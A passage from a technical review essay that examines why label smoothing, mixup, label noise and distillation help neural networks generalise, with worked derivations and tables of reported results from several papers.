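| Pets | 92.30 | 91.96 | 92.93 |

MaxSup recovered about half or more of what label smoothing lost, but standard training was still best on five of the six datasets. The partial recovery is probably because MaxSup squeezes each class less tightly than label smoothing does. The average spread within a class, measured on the training images, was 0.311 with one-hot labels, 0.263 with label smoothing and 0.293 with MaxSup. Simon Kornblith and colleagues had already linked tight classes to poor transfer in a comparison of many losses.

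Fine-tuning the whole network gave a different ranking. On semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, a DeiT-Small pretrained with one-hot labels scored 42.1 on mean intersection over union, compared with 42.4 for label smoothing and 42.8 for MaxSup. The drop in transfer performance may therefore occur mainly when the features are frozen.

### Mixup as shrinking plus noise

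Mixup changes the inputs as well, so its penalty is harder to find. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, begin with an exact rewriting. In every mix, call the more heavily weighted example i, its weight θ and its partner j. Because i and j play symmetric roles, this relabelling changes nothing. Now hold i fixed and average over all partners and weights. If θ̄ is the average of θ, and x̄ and ȳ are the average input and label of the training set, the average mixed example is

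x̃ᵢ = x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄)

ỹᵢ = ȳ + θ̄(yᵢ − ȳ).

Each mix equals this average plus random perturbations of the input and the label, both of which average to zero. Mixup is therefore standard training on shrunken data with added noise.

At α = 1, θ̄ is 0.75. A pixel with brightness 200 in a dataset with average brightness 120 shrinks to 180. With ten balanced classes, the label shrinks to 0.775 for the correct class and 0.025 for each other class, as in label smoothing with ε = 0.25. The noise is more unusual because it disturbs the input and the label together, whereas methods such as dropout disturb only the network's input or its internal activations. When mixup's noise makes a cat picture look more like a dog, it also moves the label towards dog.

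This rewriting suggests a remedy for the mismatch in contrast between mixed training images and ordinary test images. Carratino and colleagues shrink the contrast of each test image by the same factor θ̄, then reverse the shrinking on the output side. With balanced classes, the second step divides the logits by θ̄. This makes the predictions more confident but doesn't change how the classes are ranked, so any change in accuracy must come from shrinking the image's contrast.

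With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the change improved accuracy, test loss and calibration overall. As expected, the benefit was larger for larger α, and the same change made networks with standard training worse. On ImageNet the gain was tiny: accuracy rose from 77.54 to 77.64 per cent at α = 0.25 and from 77.66 to 77.80 per cent at α = 0.5. On artificially corrupted images the change usually did harm, and the harm grew with the severity of the corruption. Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images at α = 0.5 fell from 47.6 to 47.2 per cent. The theory assumes that test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so it does not cover corrupted images.

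### Penalties on slope and curvature

To turn the noise into a penalty, Carratino and colleagues approximate the loss around each shrunken example with a second-order Taylor expansion. The noise averages to zero, so only its variances and covariances remain. For cross-entropy, this adds three terms to the loss. The most informative penalises the difference between the network's slope (how fast its logits change with the input) and the slope of a good linear model of the same data. An ordinary smoothness penalty would instead pull the network's slope towards zero.

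This penalty depends on the network's confidence and vanishes when the prediction is certain. The softened labels prevent such certainty, so the penalty stays active even on easy examples. That would explain why softened labels and mixed inputs work better together than separately.

To check the approximation, they trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss. Its accuracy and loss closely followed those of ordinary mixup, but they had to leave out the term involving the network's curvature because it made training unstable. The expansion is also accurate only for small perturbations, and mixup's are often large. At α = 1, the lighter image has more than a quarter of the weight in half of all mixes. A test on one small network is weak evidence that the size of the perturbations doesn't matter for larger networks.

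*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) derives a simpler expansion by first removing the soft labels. The loss against a target of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog is 0.7 times the loss against cat plus 0.3 times the loss against dog. Choosing one of the two one-hot labels at random, with those probabilities, gives the same average loss. Heavily weighted examples are chosen more often, so the weight λ of the chosen example follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution. On average, mixup is therefore equivalent to training with the original one-hot labels on inputs that contain a random amount of another image.

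The mixed input is xᵢ + (1 − λ)(xⱼ − xᵢ), a step from xᵢ towards another example. Expanding the loss in powers of 1 − λ gives the ordinary loss plus three terms, two involving the network's slope and one its curvature. For logistic regression on data with mean zero, they simplify these to a single penalty,

½ × c × (average of p(1 − p)) × wᵀΣw,

where p is the predicted probability, w the weight vector and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. The last factor is the variance of the logits over the training set. Like the penalty z² in Beck and colleagues' linear classifier, this one is therefore strongest in directions where the data vary most.

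The simplification breaks down because of the constant c, which is the average of ((1 − λ)/λ)². This average is infinite for α of 1 or less, which covers the usual settings for both ImageNet and CIFAR. For α above 1 it equals (α + 1)/(α − 1), so it falls from 3 at α = 2 towards 1 as the mixing gets stronger, when it should rise. These problems come from rescaling each mix so that the chosen example has full weight, which makes the perturbation very large when λ is close to zero. The three-term version avoids this rescaling problem, but it is still an expansion for small steps. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found it accurate in tests with logistic regression and a two-layer network on two interlocking crescents of points.

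### What the penalty does for generalisation

A penalty helps generalisation if it leaves a set of functions too limited to fit noise. Rademacher complexity measures this by how well the best function in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1. For linear predictors whose mixup penalty stays below a limit γ, Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove that the complexity is at most

max((γ/ρ)^(1/4), (γ/ρ)^(1/2)) × √(rank(Σ)/n),

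where n is the number of examples and ρ is a constant that depends on the distribution of the inputs. The possible difference between training loss and loss on new data shrinks with this bound. The rank of Σ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. If inputs with 3,072 values vary in only 100 directions, the square root is about 0.045 for 50,000 examples. The same technique applied to weight decay puts all 3,072 dimensions in place of the rank, which gives about 0.25.

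That comparison overstates mixup's advantage, because real photographs vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, and the rank counts a direction with negligible variance the same as any other. The theorem for neural networks is even narrower, covering only two-layer networks with squared error, and only when the mixing happens in the hidden layer, as in Manifold Mixup.

Kimura (2020), in *Why Mixup Improves the Model Performance*, derives a smaller complexity bound from the shrinking of the inputs, without using the labels. This argument needs a fixed limit on the weights, because otherwise a linear classifier can cancel the shrinking with larger weights.

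### Strengthening the penalty directly

*MixupE* (Zou, Verma and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers don't replace mixup with its second-order penalty because the penalty is complicated, differs for every input and leaves too much out. Continuing the expansion produces terms for slopes, curvatures and derivatives of every higher order. Mixup includes all these terms in one ordinary training step, whereas calculating them separately would take far more computation.

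They therefore keep mixup and strengthen only the first-order term. For inputs with mean zero and a network whose output scales in proportion to its input, this term depends on

z_y − (p₁z₁ + … + p_K z_K),

the correct logit minus the average logit weighted by the network's own probabilities. Label smoothing has nearly the same expression, with a plain average in place of the weighted one. It also has the same flaw, because the difference is usually negative when the network is wrong, and lowering it then makes matters worse. Zou and colleagues found such wrong signs early in training on CIFAR-10. Their method, MixupE, penalises the absolute value instead. MaxSup repairs label smoothing in much the same spirit.

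On ImageNet, replacing mixup with MixupE raised accuracy from 77.2 to 77.7 per cent for ResNet-50, from 79.7 to 80.4 for a vision transformer and from 80.8 to 81.6 for a network that combines both designs. Training took about 1.3 times as long. The experiment most relevant to the penalty view adds the same term to standard training, without mixing. The table shows the average error over five runs of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

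| Training | Error, per cent |
|---|---|
| Standard | 24.68 |
| Mixup | 23.03 |
| Standard plus penalty | 22.42 |
| Mixup plus penalty (MixupE) | 20.23 |

The penalty alone did slightly better than mixup, and combining them did better than either alone. This penalty doesn't create a finite target, because it shrinks to zero as the network's predicted probability for the correct class approaches 1.

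MixupE's error stayed between 20.2 and 21.0 per cent as the penalty's strength rose a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1. A penalty multiplied by 0.0001 should leave mixup almost unchanged, yet the error was nearly three points lower than mixup's. MixupE also passes the unmixed images through the network at every step, which can shift the running averages the network uses to normalise its activations. Some of the gain over mixup may come from this shift rather than from the penalty.

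### Mixing predictions instead of inputs

El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) start from probability theory in *Mixup Regularization*. Their method, ProbMix, passes two real inputs through the network separately, raises the predicted distributions to the powers λ and 1 − λ, and multiplies them together. For a classifier, this is the same as averaging the logits with weights λ and 1 − λ. The loss compares the result with the mixed label.

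For a linear classifier, the average of two examples' logits equals the logits of their averaged input, so ProbMix and mixup are equivalent. They differ in deep networks because ProbMix evaluates the network, and so restricts its outputs, only at the real examples and not at points between them. If two examples of opposite classes have logit gaps of g and −g, the loss for a nearly equal mix is lowest when g is about 2, so ProbMix discourages extreme logits without training the network on blended images.

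If mixup worked only by restraining outputs at the training examples, ProbMix should match it in accuracy. The evidence so far is too limited to tell whether it does. In a test with 100 points arranged in three rings, all the methods had similar accuracy, and standard training was among the best. ProbMix and its variants improved the predicted uncertainty in most of the regression and share-price tests. El-Laham and colleagues leave images and a theory of generalisation to future work.

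### Penalty or target

Rewriting a loss exactly doesn't change it, so the rewriting can't show which description explains the gain. Mixup, for example, has the same average loss as two different versions. In the version by Carratino and colleagues, the labels are soft and the inputs keep three quarters of their contrast on average at α = 1. In the version by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, the labels are one-hot and the inputs keep two thirds. Anyone who credits the soft labels, or a particular amount of shrinking, has to explain why an equivalent formula can do without it.

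The two views do make different predictions about losses that aren't equivalent. MaxSup and label smoothing have the same best output for every training example. If only this target output mattered, they should perform equally well once a network fits its training data. ImageNet is a poor test of this because networks usually misclassify some of the training images. On CIFAR-100, which large networks can fit almost completely, MaxSup's advantage was only 0.2 to 0.3 points for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. This is roughly what we'd expect if the target determines performance when the network can reach it and the penalty matters otherwise. MaxSup's 0.8-point advantage for ResNet-18 fits this pattern less well.

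If the changed labels act as a penalty, accuracy should peak at some strength and fall on either side, because a penalty normally trades fit against simplicity. If they instead give the network a target it can reach, they should work about equally well over a wide range of strengths. Guo et al. found a plateau for ε between 0.02 and 0.8, which favours the target view. However, the penalty in MixupE lowered the error of standard training without any finite target, which favours the penalty view, although the results also changed little with the penalty's strength, which is a reason for caution.

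Unlabelled images would allow a cleaner test of whether the pull towards uniform predictions is what helps. KL(u‖p) doesn't involve the label, so a training program could apply it to these images, and if the pull is what helps, it should help there too. Methods for learning from unlabelled images often reward confident predictions instead, which suggests that the pull is useful mainly for offsetting the push from a one-hot label towards full confidence.

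## View three: softened labels describe uncertain or wrong labels better

On the third view, soft targets help because they are closer to the true label probabilities, or because they limit the damage from wrong labels. For the blurred picture that is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, a one-hot "cat" label overstates how certain anyone can be, and three in ten annotations would be a one-hot "dog".

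Most datasets contain each picture only once, and a large network can fit that picture's one-hot label whether or not the label is right. One-hot labels would do no harm if the dataset had unlimited copies of each picture, each labelled separately.

### Adding noise to protect against noise

Label smoothing is an odd remedy for wrong labels because its target is the average result of replacing a share ε of the labels with random classes, which is also how researchers simulate label noise. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) write in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* that smoothing apparently amplifies the problem. If random classes have already replaced 40 per cent of the labels, smoothing with ε = 0.1 raises the random share to 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46 per cent.

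A standard remedy, loss correction, does the opposite. It uses the known noise rate to undo the average effect of the noise. If random classes replaced a share r of the labels, one version of the method trains on

corrected label = (y − r/K) / (1 − r), for every class.

With ten classes and r = 0.4, the annotated class gets 1.6 and every other class gets −0.067. These values average to the correct label, although they aren't probabilities. The annotated class is the true one in 64 per cent of cases, so the true class averages 0.64 × 1.6 − 0.36 × 0.067 = 1, and every other class averages 0. The formula is label smoothing with a negative strength, −r/(1 − r), which here is −0.67.

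Lukasik and colleagues nevertheless found ordinary smoothing competitive with loss correction on noisy data, so adding noise and removing it both seem to help. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, compared positive and negative smoothing with other methods on CIFAR images. They randomly changed a share of the training labels to other classes and trained a ResNet-34. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

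| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% changed | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.45 | 82.72 | 74.04 | 48.20 | 38.27 |
| Loss correction | 84.85 | 84.98 | 73.97 | 53.04 | 41.59 |
| Label smoothing | 90.24 | 83.78 | 75.01 | 55.17 | 41.63 |
| Negative smoothing | 89.05 | 84.85 | 77.82 | 58.47 | 46.58 |
| ELR | 92.57 | 91.32 | 88.86 | 68.03 | 60.49 |

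Label smoothing beats standard training in every column and loss correction in four of the five, but negative smoothing overtakes it as the noise increases. These are the best accuracies reached at any point in training, so methods that later memorise the wrong labels look better than they would at the end of training. ELR pulls the network towards its own earlier predictions and, unlike both kinds of smoothing, uses information about the individual image. It is far more accurate than either at high noise.

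### Why a negative strength can help

Wei and colleagues treat label noise as smoothing that has already happened. Suppose the best strength on clean labels would be ε\*. Noise leaves a share 1 − r of the original label in place, and smoothing then keeps a share 1 − ε of that. To end up with the ideal amount, we need (1 − r)(1 − ε) = 1 − ε\*, so

ε = (ε\* − r) / (1 − r).

The best smoothing strength is positive when the noise rate r is below ε\*, zero when they are equal, and negative when r is above ε\*. For example, if ε\* = 0.1 and r = 0.4, the best strength is −0.5.

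A negative smoothing strength can balance the gradients from correct and wrong labels. In the example with ten classes and r = 0.4, suppose the network is certain of the true class of every image. Under standard training, the correctly labelled images produce no gradient, while the 36 per cent with wrong labels push the true class's logit down with strength 1, so the network becomes less certain. With the corrected labels, each correctly labelled image pushes the true logit up with strength 0.6, and each mislabelled one pushes it down with strength 1.067. The totals are 0.64 × 0.6 and 0.36 × 1.067, both 0.384, so they cancel and the network can stay certain of the true class.

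A small dataset of DNA sequences called Splice shows the predicted reversal. With clean labels, accuracy was 98.0 per cent at a strength of 0.8 and 94.3 per cent at −8. When 40 per cent of the labels in each class were wrong, it was 76.0 and 84.5 per cent. The results on CIFAR-10 are less tidy:

| Smoothing strength | Clean labels | 20% changed | 40% changed | 60% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92.91 | 88.88 | 81.48 | 73.16 |
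| 0.4 | 93.05 | 87.13 | 81.50 | 74.21 |
| 0 | 91.44 | 85.08 | 80.42 | 75.34 |
| −1 | 92.58 | 88.58 | 81.95 | 76.20 |
| −6 | 93.14 | 88.94 | 84.52 | 77.42 |

At 60 per cent noise, positive smoothing lowers accuracy and negative smoothing raises it, as predicted. At 20 per cent, strong positive and strong negative smoothing work equally well. The formula also gives the wrong strength. If the best strength on clean labels were 0, the formula would give about −0.3, −0.8 and −2 for the three noise levels, but −6, the most negative value tested, did best at all three. For both signs of smoothing, Wei and colleagues report the better result from two procedures, one of which starts from a network already trained in the ordinary way. This probably exaggerates the benefit of smoothing over the baseline, and may be why −6 appears to help even with clean labels.

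Labelling errors in real datasets are rarely spread evenly across classes, since people confuse cats with dogs more often than with lorries. When Wei and colleagues used such uneven noise on CIFAR-10, positive smoothing gave higher accuracy at a noise rate of 20 per cent (90.5 against 89.7 per cent), while negative smoothing was slightly better at a noise rate of 30 per cent (88.3 against 87.9).

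Negative smoothing is also harder to train with. It rewards wide logit gaps instead of penalising them, so the loss has no lower limit. On one small dataset the average loss fell below −60,000. The method has no finite target, and its penalty has the wrong sign for a regulariser, so its success under heavy noise is hard to explain with the first two views. That success fits the third view, which predicts that the best correction depends on how wrong the labels are.

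### The best strength for loss and for accuracy

Chen and colleagues worked out the best positive strength for a network that fits its smoothed training labels exactly. Suppose a share a of the labels is correct, and the network gives probability p to whichever class the label names. Measured against the true classes, its average loss is

−a ln p − (1 − a) ln((1 − p)/(K − 1)),

which is lowest at p = a. With ten classes and 80 per cent of labels correct, the loss is 0.94 at p = 0.8 and 1.37 at p = 0.99. If the test labels contain the same kind of noise, the best p is lower still, at 0.64, the chance that two independent noisy labels for the same image agree. Measurements with a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 closely matched the predicted test losses.

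This strongly supports the idea that a smoothed label describes noisy data better, but only as measured by the loss. In the formula, the network always predicts the labelled class, so its accuracy is a for any p above 1/K. Smoothing therefore makes the network less confident in its mistakes but doesn't reduce their number.

In the experiments on MNIST, the best accuracy required much stronger smoothing than the lowest loss. Weak smoothing, with p around 0.95, raised accuracy only when at least about 90 per cent of the labels were correct. With more noise, it lowered accuracy by up to eight points compared with no smoothing. When 85 per cent or fewer of the labels were correct, the error had two low points, one at very strong smoothing and a shallower one at no smoothing.

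Lu, Xu and He (2023), in *Rethinking Label Refurbishment*, also found that extreme smoothing strengths work. With random label noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best positive strengths were 0.8 and 0.9, and most negative strengths also beat standard training. They explain the success of high positive strengths by the fact that strong smoothing keeps a network's weights close to their starting values, which limits its ability to memorise wrong labels.

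Their mathematics doesn't fully support this explanation. They approximate a very wide network by a linear model with squared error, in which the output for each class is a fixed linear function of the training labels. Smoothing then multiplies all the outputs by 1 − ε and adds the same amount to every class. This doesn't change which class has the highest output, so networks trained with smoothed and standard labels make identical decisions. Hanselle and colleagues' result for linear predictors had the same consequence. The gain in real networks must come from something the approximation leaves out, such as the cross-entropy loss or features that change during training.

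Whether smoothing helps may also depend on when training stops. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analysed a two-layer network trained on data in which some labels are permanently wrong. The network first fits the correctly labelled examples and later memorises the wrong labels, which makes it worse on new data. Stopping training early is therefore a common defence. Chen and colleagues found no clear relationship between smoothing strength and accuracy at the best stopping point, and suggested that smoothing may be unnecessary if training stops in time.

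Mixup also reduces the memorisation of corrupted labels, as Zhang, Cisse and colleagues reported in the original mixup paper. This is probably because a mislabelled image almost never appears unmixed, so the network has no fixed input to associate with the wrong class. The mixed label itself hardly describes the data better, since averaging a wrong label with another label leaves it partly wrong.

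### How memorised mistakes spread out the other examples

Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2023), in *Memorization-Dilation*, argue that memorising a wrong label also harms the features of correctly labelled images. To place a cat mislabelled as a dog among the dogs, a network has to exaggerate some accidental detail of that picture. Other cat images share the detail to varying degrees, so their features move too, and the cluster of cats spreads out, which the paper calls dilation.

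They trained networks with nine hidden layers to distinguish two classes from each of four image datasets, with label noise rates from 2.5 to 40 per cent. They measured memorisation as the distance between the features of a mislabelled training image and the average features of test images from its true class. They measured dilation as the spread of test images within each class, relative to the distance between classes.

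At low and moderate levels, dilation rose roughly linearly with memorisation. Networks with and without label smoothing (ε = 0.1) followed the same line, but at a given noise rate the smoothed networks memorised less, had tighter test clusters and were more accurate in almost every setting. The exceptions were on CIFAR-10 with very little noise.

Nguyen and colleagues added this linear relationship to the free-feature model used to study neural collapse. In the original model, a network can freely put any training image anywhere, so a wrong label has no side effects. In theirs, moving a mislabelled image towards the wrong cluster requires a proportional increase in dilation. Training therefore balances lower loss on the mislabelled images against higher loss on the rest. They prove that, for two classes and low label noise, the best balance has less dilation with smoothing than without it.

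The proof relies heavily on the finite logit gap. Smoothed networks need smaller logits, so their class centres lie closer together and the features of a mislabelled image have a shorter distance to move. In the model, the relative dilation needed to memorise the mistakes completely is proportional to the distance between the centres. A strong weight penalty would also bring the centres closer, so the benefit may not be specific to soft labels. The result also depends on measuring memorisation as an absolute distance. If only the distance relative to the gap between clusters mattered, complete memorisation would require the same dilation in both networks. The shared line in the experiments supports the absolute measure, though only for two classes at a time.

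This account explains why smoothing could help on datasets with few outright errors. An image that resembles another class can have the same effect as a mislabelled one, because the network must separate it from images that look very similar. Jinxin Zhou and colleagues found that large networks trained to convergence on clean data have nearly the same test accuracy with and without smoothing. This account would also explain that finding, which Nguyen and colleagues discuss.

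### What a better-informed target adds

If soft targets help by describing the label probabilities, more accurate ones should help more. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, split the error of a soft target into two parts. Write ηₖ for the true probability of class k, q for the target, and y for the annotated class. The KL divergence of the target from the truth is

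KL(η‖q) = (1 − η_y) × (divergence among the other classes) + η_y ln(η_y/q_y) + (1 − η_y) ln((1 − η_y)/(1 − q_y)).

The first term depends only on how the target divides the remaining probability among the other classes, while the last two depend only on how much probability it gives the annotated class. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the blurred picture, labelled "cat" in a ten-class problem.

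| Target | Cat | Dog | Each other class | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Smoothed, with the right probability for cat | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.66 |
| Remainder given to dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| True probabilities | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The best smoothing strength removes only about a fifth of the ordinary smoothed label's error, while naming the right alternative class removes more than four fifths. Even with the right alternative named, the probability for cat is still far off. This suggests that an annotator's second choice is more useful to people collecting labels than how confident the annotator is in the first.

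Sugiyama and Uchida tested the idea on eight datasets, using 500 to 10,000 training examples. They trained a network on each dataset, treated its outputs as the true probabilities, and drew one label per example from them. They then trained new networks on several versions of these labels. One version gave 0.9 to the drawn label and 0.1 to the most likely other class, and another split the 0.1 between the two most likely other classes. Both beat one-hot labels, label smoothing and self-distillation (where the teacher and student have the same design) on every dataset and at every training size, and only training on the true probabilities did better.

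The comparison favours the informed targets. When the drawn label isn't the most likely class, the most likely other class is the best answer, so the target partly reveals the mistake. For example, a cat picture that happens to get the label "dog" receives 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat. Some of the gain may come from these hints rather than from a better description of ambiguity. The informed targets also depend on the true probabilities, which real annotators wouldn't know.

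The paper also proves an upper bound on the classifier's expected loss that depends on D, the average divergence between the targets and the truth. One part of the bound shrinks like 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. Another part is multiplied by √D and shrinks only like 1/n^(1/4), so poor targets slow the improvement. Part of the bound remains however large n is. This result fits the third view, but it can't show that soft targets beat one-hot labels. One-hot labels make D infinite when an input is ambiguous, so the bound doesn't restrict the loss from standard training, even though standard training would find the true probabilities with unlimited data. The bound treats the error in each target as permanent, but the errors in one-hot labels cancel over many examples.

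People can supply informed labels directly. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published CIFAR-10H, which records how about 50 people classified each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They reported that training on the proportion of people who chose each class made classifiers more robust. In Collins and colleagues' experiment with mixed images, the labels that included people's uncertainty also matched human judgements best. Both results favour informed labels, but neither shows why uniform smoothing raises ordinary test accuracy.

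### Why a teacher's probabilities help

Distillation is a cheaper source of informed targets. When the student learns from both the label and the teacher, at a temperature of 1, its target is in effect

(1 − β)y + β × (the teacher's probabilities),

where β is the teacher's share. Since label smoothing is the case of a teacher that gives every class the same probability, Li Yuan and colleagues described distillation in 2020 as a learned form of label smoothing.

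Aditya Menon and colleagues gave a statistical reason why the learned version should be better. Suppose a network gives the blurred picture a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. Its loss is 0.11 if the label is "cat" and 2.30 if it is "dog", and the true average is 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.76. A one-hot label gives a loss of either 0.11 or 2.30, while a target equal to the true probabilities gives 0.76 every time, so training has less random variation to overfit. A real teacher only approximates the true probabilities. Medina and colleagues summarise the resulting theory, in which a closer approximation gives a tighter limit on the student's error.

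Even a teacher trained on no more data than the student can add information to a single label. Its output for a blurred picture of a cat also reflects the labels of many similar pictures, so it may still rate "cat" as more likely even if the annotator of this picture chose "dog".

Yuan and colleagues found that a poorly trained teacher, much less accurate than the student, could still improve the student. Such a teacher estimates the label probabilities badly, so part of the benefit must come from using soft targets at all, not from the information in them. Lukasik and colleagues found that smoothing the teacher helps when the training labels are noisy, whereas others had found that it can harm the student when the labels are clean.

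Uniform smoothing uses none of this information. It also leaves the ratio of signal to noise in the labels unchanged, because it multiplies by 1 − ε both the difference between a typical cat's label and a typical dog's and the random variation between labels. The only error it corrects is the labels' complete certainty. On clear pictures, this makes the labels less accurate, and their divergence from the truth rises from 0 to 0.09 at ε = 0.1.

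I therefore think the third view explains much of the benefit of distillation and human labels, and why smoothing lowers the loss on noisy data. It is a weak explanation of why smoothing raises accuracy on clean datasets, where the gain more likely comes from how the network reaches its target, as the first two views propose.

### Fresh label noise at every step

Random replacement and smoothing have the same average gradient, but training with them can lead to different solutions. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, prove that randomly flipping training labels can help a two-layer, two-class network generalise. Each input has two patches. One contains a signal, a pattern that is the same in every example except for its sign, which gives the class. The other contains random noise that differs in every example and is much stronger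 than the signal. The network can fit the training labels either by learning the signal or by memorising each example's noise.

Standard training memorises the training data, so the training loss becomes arbitrarily small, but the network misclassifies at least 24 per cent of new examples. If the algorithm instead flips each label with a small probability, redrawing the flips at every step, the training loss stays high and the error on new examples becomes very small. In a simulation with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 10 per cent flips, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy kept rising.

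Suppose the network has memorised an example well enough to give its label a probability of 0.9. The unflipped label, seen nine times in ten, pushes the logit up with strength 0.1, and the flipped label, seen one time in ten, pushes it down with strength 0.9. These pushes cancel on average, whereas a smoothed label of 0.9 would produce no push at all. But each update in this network multiplies the memorised part by a factor, and a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves only 99 per cent of the original, so the flips gradually shrink the memorised part. The signal is common to all the examples, so the effects of the flips on it largely cancel within each step, and it can continue to grow.

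With a fixed smoothed label, the network could reach the target by memorisation alone. Every gradient would then be zero, so the network would stop learning the signal. Label flips and fixed smoothing therefore differ in effect even though their average loss is the same, but the theorem covers only one simple architecture, a particular activation function and data with a weak signal. On CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise, a deeper network also benefited from label flips, and the benefit grew as the noise became stronger.

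*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of randomness even more clearly. The network predicts a number instead of a class, and each training step adds either +σ or −σ to the correct answer with equal probability. The noise averages to zero, so replacing it with its average would give standard training.

The noise makes the second-layer weights jump back and forth. For squared error, the algebra of one training step shows that each jump reduces the squared length of a first-layer neuron's weights by roughly the square of the jump. Jumps in opposite directions cancel in the second layer, but their squares add up, so the first-layer weights steadily shrink. This moves the network out of the lazy regime, in which the weights barely change and the network acts like a linear model with fixed features. Once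 the weights are small, the neurons can turn towards the correct solution. The proof for this last phase assumes training without label noise.

Randomly flipping training labels at rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by around 1.5 points. The networks were trained without weight decay or momentum, so the gain might be smaller in normal training, where weight decay already shrinks the weights. The result agrees with Xie and colleagues' early experiment on LeNet.

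## View four: changed labels alter which features are learned

Several networks can classify every training image correctly for different reasons. One might recognise aeroplanes by the nose, another by the tail, and a third by memorised accidental details of each photograph. They would disagree about a new picture that shows only a tail. On the fourth view, label smoothing and mixup improve generalisation because they change which of these patterns the network relies on. The random label flips discussed earlier are one example, since they reduced memorised noise and let the signal grow. For mixup and label smoothing, the theoretical results seem to conflict. Some papers prove that mixup makes a network learn more features, while another proves that both methods can make it drop all but the one that varies least.

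### Images made of patches

This view is hard to test on photographs, because nobody can list the features of a cat. Theorists therefore use synthetic data with known features. Each input consists of several patches, and each patch is a vector of d numbers. Some patches contain a feature, which is a fixed vector, and others contain random noise. The features are at right angles to one another, so a neuron's weights w can grow along one feature v without growing along the rest. The inner product w·v measures how much the neuron has learned about v. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used such data to explain why distillation and averaging several networks help, and the work on mixup adapts their model.

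*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, by Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023, a different team from the one behind MixupE), uses data with two classes, where one patch in each example identifies the class. In most examples that patch contains the common feature of the class, and in a small share ρ it contains a rare one. One of the paper's illustrations is brown cows, which are common, and black cows, which are rare. Flipping or rotating a picture of a brown cow never produces a black one, so ordinary augmentation can't make up for the shortage. A few other patches contain faint copies of a common feature from a randomly chosen class, which can mislead the network. The remaining patches are pure noise.

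Their network has two layers. To score a class, it takes the inner product of each patch with each of that class's neurons, squares the results and adds them up.

### Why standard training misses the rare feature

Because of the square, the push along any direction is proportional to what the neuron has already learned in that direction. What it has learned therefore grows exponentially, and the growth rates determine what the network learns first. A pattern's growth rate depends on how many examples contain it and on the squared length of its vector. In the theory, rare examples are a fraction of about n^(−3/4) of the n training examples, and each noise patch has a squared length of about √n. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and takes n = 10,000.

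| Direction | Examples containing it | Squared length | Relative growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common feature | nearly all | 1 | 1 |
| Noise patch of one example | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rare feature | 10 | 1 | 0.001 |

The network learns the common features first and fits most of the data with them. The ten rare examples still have a high loss, but the network learns their noise ten times as fast as the feature they share. It therefore memorises the noise, which brings the loss on these examples close to zero, so training no longer strengthens the rare feature.

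The memorised noise doesn't help the model classify a new rare example, so its prediction depends on the faint copies of common features, which point to the wrong class about half the time. Zou and colleagues prove that a model trained the standard way misclassifies at least a fraction ρ/2.01 of new examples.

This also limits how much accuracy the mechanism can explain. If one example in a thousand is rare, learning the rare examples perfectly adds only 0.05 percentage points. For rare features to explain all of mixup's 1.4-point gain with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, nearly 3 per cent of the images would have to depend on them. That seems possible for photographs, but nobody has counted how many images do.

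### How mixing strengthens the rare feature

Suppose a neuron has learned the common feature v well, with w·v = 1, but has barely learned the rare feature v′, with w·v′ = 0.001. The derivative of a squared inner product with respect to w is twice the inner product times the patch, so a patch that contains only v′ pushes the neuron along v′ with strength 2 × 0.001 = 0.002.

Mixing a brown cow and a black cow so that their feature patches coincide gives the patch 0.7v + 0.3v′. The neuron's inner product with this patch is 0.7003, almost all from the common feature v. The push along v′ is 2 × 0.7003 × 0.3 = 0.42, about 200 times as strong as without mixing. Because the neuron already responds to v in the mixed patch, it also learns the patch's other feature, v′.

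The black cow may also be mixed with a horse, which could cause the horse neurons to learn the black-cow feature. Early in training this effect cancels, because two equally common cases have opposite effects. When the horse has the larger weight, the label is mostly horse and training strengthens the feature in the horse neurons; when the cow has the larger weight, the label is mostly cow and training weakens it by the same amount. Mixing two cows strengthens the feature in the cow neurons whichever cow has the larger weight, so overall the feature becomes associated with the correct class.

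The cancellation requires the network's predictions to be near one half, which is true only early in training. So Zou and colleagues prove that mixup reaches almost zero test error at some point during training, but not that the error stays that low.

They also simulated the model with 300 examples, one in ten of them rare. With standard training, the model learned the common features but much less of the rare ones, while with mixup it learned both. Turning mixup off halfway through the 20,000 steps left the rare features intact and strengthened the common ones.

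### Stopping mixup early

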